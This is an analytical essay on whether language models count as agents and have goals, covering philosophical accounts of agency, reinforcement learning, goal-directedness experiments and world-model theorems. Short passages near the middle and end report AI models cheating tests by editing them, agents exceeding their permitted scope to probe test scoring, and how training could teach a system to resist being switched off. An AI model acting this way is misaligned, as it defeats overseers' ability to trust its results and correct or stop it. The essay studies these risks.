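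During training, AlexNet was given the correct answer for every image, and its own answers didn't affect which image came next. A reinforcement learner gets only a reward, and its actions change the situations it meets later, so it can learn to do something that brings no immediate reward because it leads to rewards later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that being capable of it makes reinforcement learners agents in a minimal sense.

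His main example is a program that learned to play Atari games with a method called Q-learning. Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the program adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that picking up a key earns nothing, but that the key opens a door worth 10 points, and γ is 0.9. All the estimates start at zero, and for simplicity the program corrects each error in full. The first time it opens the door, its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so picking up the key now has a high value although it has never earned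 a point.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment are capable of a richer form of agency, which he calls action for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that any agent must have a similar ability, which is to model what would happen if it took different actions.

The last notion, autonomous agency, comes from biology and embodied theories of mind. An autonomous agent maintains itself and acts according to norms that arise from its own need to continue existing. People who say that language models lack agency in principle usually mean this kind of agency.

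### Barandiaran and Almendros's three conditions

The philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, measure language models against three conditions that Barandiaran had earlier set out with other colleagues.

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and by doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: some things are good or bad for the system because its continued existence depends on them.
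- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself regulates its dealings with its environment according to those norms, so that it is the source of what it does.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its parts and its membrane, which makes sugar good for it and poisons bad, and it adjusts its swimming accordingly. The last condition is separate from the others because when a nurse's care serves a hospital patient's needs, the nurse is the one acting. The conditions apply to more than metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros think a person's habits also form a network that sustains itself through activity, so someone who identifies as a philosopher has norms that go beyond survival.

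They conclude that language models fail the individuality condition because people build, power and maintain them. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. They also say that a model's activity does not directly affect the model itself. That is true of a finished model in use, but too strong for training, since in reinforcement learning a model's own attempts determine how its parameters change. Even then, the developers' software scores the attempts and makes the changes, so the model isn't sustaining itself.

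Barandiaran and Almendros argue that models fail the normativity condition because a model's continued existence doesn't depend on what it does. A bacterium that stops acting falls apart, whereas a model's parameters can sit on a disk indefinitely. The model's standards of success come from a loss function or reward that developers chose. Barandiaran and Almendros also cite as evidence that models can find mistakes in their earlier output when asked to, but never notice them otherwise. This evidence now looks weaker, since GPT-6 Astra, for example, compared its own predictions with what happened in the ARC games. But the conclusion that models fail the condition doesn't depend on it, because a system can notice that it has missed a target it didn't set.

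They think language models only partly lack interactional asymmetry. A model is basically reactive because it does nothing until a prompt arrives. But each token it writes becomes part of its next input, and a scaffold extends this effect with notes, plans, tools and messages from other models. The model then helps determine the situations it will respond to. They compare the bare model to the main character of the film Memento, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs.

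Barandiaran and Almendros therefore classify language models as automata, which can carry out complicated operations without supervision but cannot define their own identity or norms. They add that the models' output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because the training text is full of human purposes. They also concede that this classification depends on their theory of mind. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, as many philosophers and AI researchers have held, they find it difficult to deny that language models are agents.

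### Jaeger's argument that algorithms only mimic agency

Johannes Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology, goes further in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), arguing that no purely algorithmic system can be a true agent, even inside a robot. He defines general intelligence to include setting one's own goals. He argues that only living things can do this, because they manufacture themselves and so have the intrinsic goal of staying alive.

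A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, among other molecules. The proteins fold into their working shapes only in the cell's regulated interior. A membrane with transporters keeps that interior stable, and the cell builds both from the molecules it has made. Each process depends on the others, and together they produce the whole cell. Jaeger grants that a computer can simulate such a loop. But engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A simulated cell therefore doesn't build the computer it runs on, whereas a real cell's genome codes for the enzymes that read and copy it. Jaeger concludes that adding parameters or data won't produce agency, because agency depends on how a system is organised, not on its size.

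Jaeger's other main argument, about relevance, is that nothing matters to an algorithm because it isn't alive. In his view, an algorithm operates in a small world, where every problem has a defined starting state, a target state and a finite set of possible steps between them. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so they first have to work out what the problem is. Suppose we write a program to pick out the relevant facts. It needs a set of facts to search, and choosing that set is another problem of relevance, which would need another program, and so on without end. A bacterium avoids this regress because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison.

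But the bacterium's escape from the regress weakens the argument. If evolution can build in a rough sense of what is relevant, training might too. Jaeger can answer that things would then be relevant to us, not to the machine. But that answer depends entirely on self-production, so the regress adds nothing to his case.

The available evidence also counts against some of the limits Jaeger infers. He says algorithms cannot deal with common sense or ill-defined situations, yet Claude Code found and fixed the fault in Kelsey Piper's video game with very little guidance. The ARC-AGI-3 games, in which Astra had to discover the goal, are a weaker counterexample because they have a small number of exactly defined states and are therefore small worlds. Jaeger could call all of this mimicry, but if mimicry can include finding and repairing a fault, we can no longer use the label to predict what a system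 will fail to do.

### Six test cases

The four notions give different answers for the same systems.

| System | Best predicted by ascribing goals | Acts on beliefs and desires | Learned from the outcomes of its own actions | Autonomous agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Somewhat | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Cat | Yes | Yes on most theories | Yes | Yes |
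| Chess program | Yes | Only on undemanding theories | Depends how developers made it | No |
| Base model answering one prompt | Rarely | Doubtful | No | No |
| Post-trained model in a scaffold with memory and tools | Yes | Yes on most theories | Yes, after reinforcement learning | No |

Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be 20 degrees predicts its behaviour no better than its wiring does. With a bacterium, assuming that it is seeking sugar lets us predict what it will do without working out some of the chemistry. Butlin's test for agency requires learning, and the bacterium fails it if that learning must happen within one lifetime, since evolution set most of its responses. Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument, partly because without it thermostats and plants would count as agents.

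The cat is a clear case of agency except on Davidson's own view. He thought a creature without language could not have beliefs, which would mean cats never act. Most philosophers would rather give up the requirement than accept that.

Under Butlin's notion, a chess program that learned by playing against itself counts as an agent, but one whose programmers wrote all its rules doesn't, even if both play the same moves. His notion would also exclude a base model, because pretraining resembles AlexNet's training. The correct next token is always available, and the model's prediction doesn't affect which text comes next. When a base model answers a single prompt, we can usually predict its output better by asking how such a text would continue than by asking what the model wants.

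Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the case for the scaffolded model with Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controlled each resident, and software kept a file of the resident's observations, plans and goals. One resident had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the others, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify its beliefs with the statements in its file and its desires with the sentences that describe its goals. Those sentences led the system to work out means to an end and carry them out, which is roughly what Davidson's causal condition requires. This distinguishes them from a goal written in a note on a fridge, which does nothing by itself. On theories that tie desire to pleasure, the resident would still lack desires unless it was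 conscious.

The "yes" for learning from outcomes extends Butlin's argument to newer systems. When developers trained copies of the K2 flagship to use tools, an early step could contribute to success only through what it made possible later, like picking up the key. But the K2 Team ended the training with demonstrations, and another developer could use demonstrations alone to train a model to copy a successful agent. The copy might behave exactly like the original and still fail Butlin's test, so a definition of agency based on training history can't determine how dangerous a system is.

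The bacterium is an autonomous agent even though it has no beliefs and probably never learned from outcomes. The scaffolded model meets the other three notions of agency but isn't autonomous. So autonomous agency isn't a more advanced form of the other kinds, and showing that language models lack it doesn't show that they lack the rest.

### Objections to the thresholds

Many philosophical definitions of agency set a threshold that a system either meets or does not. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that thresholds modelled on humans, such as having beliefs and desires, exclude most animals. John Symons and Syed Abumusab would rather measure agency along several dimensions than set a threshold. OpenAI researchers cited by Benthall and Clark similarly grade a system by the complexity of its goals and environment, how well it adapts and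 how little supervision it needs.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend having a threshold for agency because it affects how we treat things. People trust agents with responsibilities but only rely on machines. They set the threshold at a trait that humans and higher animals share, that some things are up to them. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What an agent does also depends on its individual experience, and it can form new goals. A capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack other objects. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny this kind of agency to single-celled organisms, whose reactions seem to depend only on their species. The bacterium, which Barandiaran and Almendros use as their model agent, therefore doesn't meet this threshold, which is also reasonable.

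The objection about animals works against thresholds based on belief and desire, but not against Barandiaran and Almendros, whose conditions all living things meet. They can also agree that interactional asymmetry comes in degrees.

A more serious objection is that organisms didn't choose their norms either. A bacterium, for example, didn't decide to value sugar. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that every autonomous system starts with goals set by a designer or, metaphorically, by mother nature. Defenders of autonomous agency can reply that a system doesn't have to choose its norms, as long as they depend on its own activity. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would stop existing without it, but a model would be no worse off if developers deleted its reward function after training.

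This difference is real and may well matter for whether anything can be good or bad for a machine. But it is a difference in where a norm comes from, not in how strongly the norm guides behaviour. A soldier, for example, may carry out an order more persistently than a plan of his own.

A scaffold might also supply what the bare model lacks. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think the residents of Smallville could be called genuine agents within their simulation, because their experiences shape their plans and their plans shape what they experience next. Park and colleagues, who built Smallville, deny that the residents' behaviour implies genuine agency. The residents also sometimes retrieved the wrong memories or embellished what they knew. For agents in the real world, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest combining this design with one like Coscientist, in which a language model searched the web and controlled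 laboratory equipment to carry out a chemical reaction.

Barandiaran and Almendros answer that a scaffold can make a model less reactive but cannot give it individuality or norms of its own. But a scaffolded model that had to earn the money for its own servers, and would be deleted if it failed, would have something to lose, which was the main thing missing under normativity. Jaeger would still object that the model didn't make its own hardware. That is consistent with his position, but making its own hardware seems unlikely to change much about how such a system pursued its goals from day to day.

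### Which notion matters for harm

To cause damage persistently, a system has to keep working toward an outcome when circumstances change. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe how psychologists test for this in rats. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, its behaviour was goal-directed, and if it keeps going there, it was following a habit. People can block a harmful habit fairly easily, because it repeats the same steps. A harmful goal is harder to block, because the system can use what it learns about the obstacle to find another way. The test does not require a system to maintain itself or set its own norms.

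A system can adapt in pursuit of a goal that it didn't choose and has no stake in. A chess program didn't choose to play for a win and loses nothing by being beaten, yet it answers each defence with a new threat. It is harmless because it can only move pieces on a board. *Agency from a causal perspective* counts a system's range of actions and its influence alongside its ability to adapt. A thermostat can only control a heater, while a language model's influence depends greatly on whether it deals only with its developers or with millions of people. A scaffold can give a model tools, which widen its range of actions, and memory, which lets a goal outlast a single conversation. These additions can make the model much more dangerous without bringing it any closer to autonomous agency.

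GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests by finding an unintended route to a good score. It didn't need to be alive to do this, but one such case doesn't show that a model has lasting goals. Experiments would have to test that.

Jaeger thinks it extremely unlikely that an autonomous AI with goals opposed to ours will escape human control, and recommends worrying about how narrow AI affects human behaviour. The best argument for his view is that a machine without a drive to survive has no reason of its own to resist being switched off. But its task may give it one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off. A system could learn to resist being switched off through Q-learning. If staying on leads to later rewards, training raises the value of actions that keep it on, just as it raised the value of picking up the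 key. The lack of autonomous agency therefore rules out an inborn drive to survive, but not goals that people assign carelessly or maliciously, or goals that training produces by accident.

A system that can't maintain itself depends on electricity and hardware that people control, so they can stop it if they notice a problem in time and still have access to the machines. This protection is much weaker against a system that could do damage in an afternoon than against one that would need years.

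Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for systems that pursue assigned goals with some independence but without human-like intentions. Systems described as tools can still pose risks. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that people who dismiss language models as mere statistics overlook the models' real capabilities and risks. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that if current models only resemble agents, people should keep fail-safes in place, because they would have no grounds for trusting the models as they trust responsible people.

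## Whether language models have goals: imitated characters and reinforcement learning

A base model can convincingly continue a general's orders and then a pacifist's letter. It would be strange to say that the model wants both to win the war and to end it. But the general does want to win, and a good continuation of his orders has to reflect that. To decide whether language models have goals, we therefore have to distinguish the model from the characters it imitates.

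### The simulator view

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous AI researcher janus, compares a base model to the laws of physics, which apply to people with goals but have no goals themselves. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. Characters can appear, oppose each other in the same scene and disappear when the text changes subject. The model writes obstacles to a character's plan as readily as the plan itself. According to janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a predictive model can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability.

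A model's predictions don't affect its training text, so pretraining doesn't reward the model for steering a text toward an ending that is easier to predict. For the same reason, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, denies that predicting the next token is a real goal.

Representing what an author believes and wants can still help a model predict the author's text, as Andreas (2022) showed in *Language Models as Agent Models* with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed the statements in set A, another third believed those in set B, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels.

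Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. After five statements from set A, the author can't believe only B, and an author who believed both sets would produce five in a row from A only one time in 32. The network can therefore assign about 97% probability to the author believing only A. It can then concentrate its predictions on half as many statements, which lowers its loss on the next one by almost one bit. Andreas found that a simple probe could identify the author type from the network's internal numbers with 98% accuracy. When he set those numbers to their average for articles by A's believers, the network wrote statements from set A 89% of the time.

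Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its neurons indicated whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy on film reviews, and fixing its value made the network write either praise or complaints. So networks can represent something like an author's intention and use it when they write. But the encyclopedia network as a whole believes neither A nor B, since its articles contradict each other.

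Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that a model may not even settle on one character. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player picks an object at the start and the other tries to guess it. They say a chatbot in the first player's role instead only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A model that wrote the object down in a hidden chain of thought could avoid this, so the result depends on how developers set the model up.

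### Whether simulated goals can do harm

A model that only simulates goals can still do harm if software carries out the actions it describes. Suppose a scaffold has a base model continue the log of a trader who will do anything to corner the copper market, and then places every order in the log on a real exchange. If a supplier refuses to sell, the most likely next entry is an approach to another supplier. A model that predicts the log accurately will therefore change its approach when it is blocked, which is the same flexible behaviour that psychologists look for when they move the water in a rat's maze.

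Shanahan and colleagues also reject the inference, although they hold that a base model has no goals of its own and that its conversation is "role-play all the way down". If a chatbot with access to email tricks someone into sending money to a bank account, the victim is harmed even if the chatbot was only playing a part. They also worry that a model could play the part of an AI that attacks people to protect itself, because stories about such AIs are common in the training data.

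A goal is less dependable when the model is simulating a character who has it. The log might turn into a story in which the trader gets caught, because such traders often get caught in fiction, and nothing in the model works to prevent it. A base model also imitates people's mistakes as well as their plans. A scaffold can repeat the description of the trader at every step, which helps keep the log from turning into a different story but does little to reduce the mistakes.

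Base models showed little sustained agency. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) cites 2023 work by Joey Hong and colleagues, who found that language models in conversation did not try to accomplish anything on their own and failed to ask clarifying questions. Sceptics also pointed out that telling models to think step by step improved their answers almost as soon as people tried it, but that no comparably simple prompt turned a base model into a persistent agent. Some inferred that prediction doesn't teach agency at any scale.

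Failing to bring out an ability with prompts is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Prompts didn't bring out very long reasoning either, and it took reinforcement learning to do that. But developers later got similar reasoning by fine-tuning a model on about a thousand examples, which seems too few to teach it from nothing. Agency could also be present in base models without prompts bringing it out. Still, the sceptics were right about how base models behaved, and developers had to add something to get useful agents.

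### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, the aim is to maximise expected reward:

J = Σ π(y) × R(y).

Here y is a whole sequence of outputs, π(y) is the probability that the model produces it, and R(y) is its reward. If the model uses tools, the average also covers the tools' possible responses. The formula has no term for existing text.

Suppose that when a program crashes in the records, programmers ask for help 60% of the time, restart the program 30% of the time and trace the fault 10% of the time. The reward is 1 if the program is running at the end of the attempt and 0 otherwise. A model that imitates the records perfectly succeeds 17% of the time, so its average reward, J, is 0.17.

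| Response to the crash | Probability after pretraining | Chance of success | First push from reinforcement learning | Probability after training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for help | 60% | 0% | −0.102 | 8% |
| Restart the program | 30% | 30% | +0.039 | 18% |
| Trace the fault | 10% | 80% | +0.063 | 74% |

A common method raises or lowers each option's score in proportion to π × (R − J), so an option gains if it does better than the model's current average. Training lowers the score for asking for help, the most probable continuation, and gives the largest increase to tracing the fault, the least probable. With no restriction, the model would end up always tracing the fault. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. With the moderate penalty used in the last column, the success rate rises from 17% to 64%, but the model becomes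 less accurate at predicting what programmers would do.

The reward also depends on the whole sequence, so training can favour a step that fixes nothing by itself, such as adding a line that prints some values. In the same way, Q-learning raised the value of picking up the key.

Reinforcement learning weakens the simulator view in two ways. The model produces the text it trains on, so it can earn more reward by influencing its later input. It also earns reward for reaching the same outcome in thousands of different situations, which favours persistence over typical behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues restricted their account to base models and acknowledged that reinforcement learning might break down the distinction between a simulator and its characters. One could still say that training selects a character, a tireless problem-solver, but that character then appears by default, without a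 prompt describing it.

A model trained for an outcome may not pursue the one its developers had in mind. If it is rewarded when a program passes an automatic test, it can earn the same reward by editing the test as by repairing the program. A successful model might have learned to fix programs, to pass tests, or just to follow habits that usually worked, and we can't determine which from its rewards.

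### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The penalised version of the objective has an exact solution, in which the new probability of a sequence is proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β).

π₀ is the original model's probability and β is the weight of the penalty, which is 0.2 in the table. Training multiplies the old probabilities by something that depends on reward, so a sequence the base model would never produce stays at zero. This suggests that reinforcement learning only selects among abilities that the base model already has.

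*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, while its trained version solves them 90% and 0% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the trained version averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained version solves only the first.

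Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The researchers concluded that this training mostly made models more likely to produce solutions the base models could already find, and sometimes made them unable to find others. Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, since faulty reasoning can still produce the right number, though the researchers checked some of the reasoning by hand.

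Others replied that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on tasks where the base model had done worst.

Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) supported the selection view with a different kind of evidence. Without any further training, they sampled from a base model in a way that favoured complete answers to which it already assigned a high probability. The method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as four, and samples from the result. Doing the same to each token's probability can favour a different answer. Suppose one opening word leads to two answers with a probability of 0.3 each, and another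 leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4. With a power of four, applying the method to the opening words gives the first word a probability of about 84%, while applying it to whole answers gives the second word about 61%. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, sampling by whole answers performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning and sometimes better, but it required much more computation per answer.

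The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because training can select only behaviour the base model already had and still produce a system that can do something the base model could not. If a task has 100 steps and the base model takes the right step 10% of the time, it will complete the task on average once in 10^100 attempts, so in practice it never will. Training that makes each step reliable lets the model complete the task. The experiments by Yue and by Karan and Du used questions with fairly short answers, where sampling can find rare successes, so they are weaker evidence about long agent tasks. Whether training created persistence or selected it hardly matters for how dangerous the system is, because people use the trained system.

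### Measuring how hard a model tries

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities toward a given goal, and measured it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

In one task, a model was given three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model could estimate a single block's height, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it took the same care in the full task. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the model's actual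 towers 16.5, the model's score is 0.75.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs per setting. None was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the result is less certain for them. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task than when estimating heights was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

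The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, including one in which a tower collapsed and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score measures a fairly general trait of a model. But a low score might also mean that the model was pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. They tested only goals stated in the prompt, and they left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies, so the low scores are weak evidence about current agents.

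A goal-directed system should also keep its goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in their *Technical Report* on goal drift, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund, with the goal of either raising profits or cutting emissions. The researchers then used emails and news articles to press the models towards the other goal. The drift score measured the drop in the share of the budget going to stocks that suited the original goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift considerably, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then kept its goal almost perfectly for over 100,000 tokens. Some drift may have been reasonable, because a human manager would also pay attention to complaints from the fund's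 stakeholders.

### Looking for maps, plans and beliefs

Two studies from February 2026 also looked inside the models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move from a start to a goal through grids 7 to 15 squares wide, shown in full as text. It chose the best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model were responding to the goal and not to familiar layouts.

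When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward it. They suspect that the model had learned from texts about games that keys mean progress. If so, habits imitated from pretraining text can still interfere with a goal in the prompt.

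They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal numbers. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. The model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map 82.5% of the time. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so the model may often have been moving sensibly toward where it represented the goal. Some of this agreement could be chance, because two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal on a fairly open grid.

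Arghal and colleagues used another probe to look for plans. Before the model began its reasoning, the probe could predict its first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. This shows that the model's internal state contains information about later moves, but not that the model uses it. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered its internal numbers in every layer at once, and they leave open whether the information about later moves affects those choices.

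In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) learned more about causes by studying simpler choices. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions with misleading suggestions, such as that the capital of France is New York, and let them reason before answering. Throughout the reasoning, they translated the model's internal states into words and compared how often each candidate answer came up. A false suggestion shifted the balance away from the true answer in both models. Gemma's median fell from 0.45 to −0.35, where a negative number means that the false answer came up more often. Llama's fell less, from 0.61 to 0.21.

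Strengthening the internal representation of the answer that the model hadn't chosen shifted the two answers' relative scores in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the model's answer stayed the same, which makes the result less impressive. The models could also judge to some extent how strongly they represented an answer. Choosing between low, medium and high, Gemma was right 39% to 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Llama reached 54% on some factual questions but did barely better than chance on puzzles about pronouns.

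Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count any decodable representation of an answer as a belief and the final answer as an action. These definitions are narrow, and the digits stored in a pocket calculator would satisfy a slightly looser version. The results support the half of Davidson's account of action in which beliefs cause behaviour, but the study did not test for desires.

### The objection that goals cannot be measured

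Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such study can measure goals objectively. If a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or relief from hunger. The mouse would make the same run in each case. A researcher has to choose one description before measuring anything, so the score partly reflects that choice. They add that a system can pursue something without representing it, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for anything yellow. Different systems might also represent the same goal in unrelated ways, so a probe that works on one could fail on another.

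To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks and had a classifier guess from each network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is their weakest evidence, and they partly concede this by saying that the choice of classifier may explain the result. Information can be present in a network without being easy to read from its raw parameters, and Arghal and colleagues could read the position of a goal from a network's activity. The small networks also only sorted points into categories, as AlexNet sorted images, so on Butlin's theory they had functions but no goals for the classifier to find.

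The problem with descriptions is more serious, but experimenters can reduce it. If we replace the cheese with a yellow sponge, a mouse that wants food and one that wants yellow things will soon behave differently. The test with the useless key similarly separated the goal in the prompt from an association with games. No finite number of such tests will rule out every alternative description, but the same is true for people and for most scientific hypotheses. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. They also accept that the method of Everitt and colleagues might avoid confusing the lack of a goal with the lack of ability to reach it, as earlier work did.

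### What competence implies about world models

We can sometimes infer more about what a system knows from its behaviour than about what it wants. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This world model is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between sequences. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls below that of the best possible agent.

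The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. We ask the agent to pull it 100 times, and let it bet with its first action on whether the door will open more than 50 times or not. If it bets on more than 50, we offer it the same bet with 60, then 70, and so on. The point where a competent agent changes its bet tells us roughly how often it "thinks" the lever works. Repeating this for every action and state recovers the whole model, with an error of at most

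√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and n is 51, the error is at most 0.11. With sequences of 201 subgoals, it is at most 0.06. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have a more accurate model than one that succeeds only at short ones. But if P is 0.01 and n is 51, the error can be about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may know nothing about rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of each action need not reveal any world model, even if it is optimal.

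The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, fixed rules and full visibility, and that the agent always responds to the same situation in the same way. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly visible environments and to agents that may respond differently to the same situation. The second extension matters for language models because software picks their tokens at random. The theorem still applies only to agents competent at the required goals, and no one has shown that a language model meets this condition in the real world.

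The theorem shows that the information can be recovered from what the agent does, not that the agent stores a separate model or consults it when planning. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and any policy for acting can be viewed as implicitly containing one. If the term is used that broadly, the theorem's conclusion is less surprising, but its bound on the error is still informative.

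The theorem implies that a system needs a world model to be competent at many goals, but having a world model doesn't give a system goals. A perfect predictor of chess records would contain a great deal of information about chess without preferring either colour. The theorem does suggest why pretraining is a useful start for building agents, since a model that has learned from text how things work already has much of what it needs to pursue goals.

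### Agents that exceeded their permitted scope

In 2026, AI developers reported several cases in which their agents had acted outside their permitted scope. METR investigated one of these cases in August and concluded that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to find out how a test would score them.

This is better evidence of goal-directedness than the experiments with grids or blocks in one respect, because nobody had designed the route the agents took. The agents used their abilities to get around obstacles, whereas many of the older models in the block experiments did not take a second measurement. We would also expect this behavior from training that rewards whatever scores well. Someone who holds the simulator view can answer that the agents were playing hackers, who are common in the training data. That may be correct, but the agents would have been just as hard to contain.

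The incident is also weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody varied the circumstances to see which outcome the agents would keep pursuing. The agents may have wanted to know how the test worked only so they could pass it, and their interest might have ended with the test. Showing that they had a lasting goal would require finding them pursuing the same thing in later tasks where doing so gained them nothing.

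## Counting parameters and synapses

The argument from the brain is that trained models, even if they pursue goals, are too simple to match people. The usual evidence is that the brain has far more synapses than any model has parameters. These counts are rough, and it isn't obvious that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter.

### Neurons and synapses in the human brain

The most quoted estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain, 86 billion, comes from a study of four men's brains. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) dissolved the brains into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the neurons' nuclei, and counted samples under a microscope. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that with only four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an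 average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion for the true average. Goriely found no good explanation for the difference. The women's brains were lighter than the men's, but among the women, heavier brains did not tend to have more neurons.

About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which language and reasoning largely depend, has only about 16 billion, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The review also cites three counts of neurons in the cortex, with averages of 10, 17 and 21 billion. In each count, the person with the most neurons had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest.

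Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates them by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halving the result because each synapse joins two neurons. With 86 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses each, this gives about 300 trillion. But the common figure of 7,000 comes from dividing the number of synapses in the cortex by the number of neurons there, so it already counts each synapse only once. Without the halving, the result is about 600 trillion.

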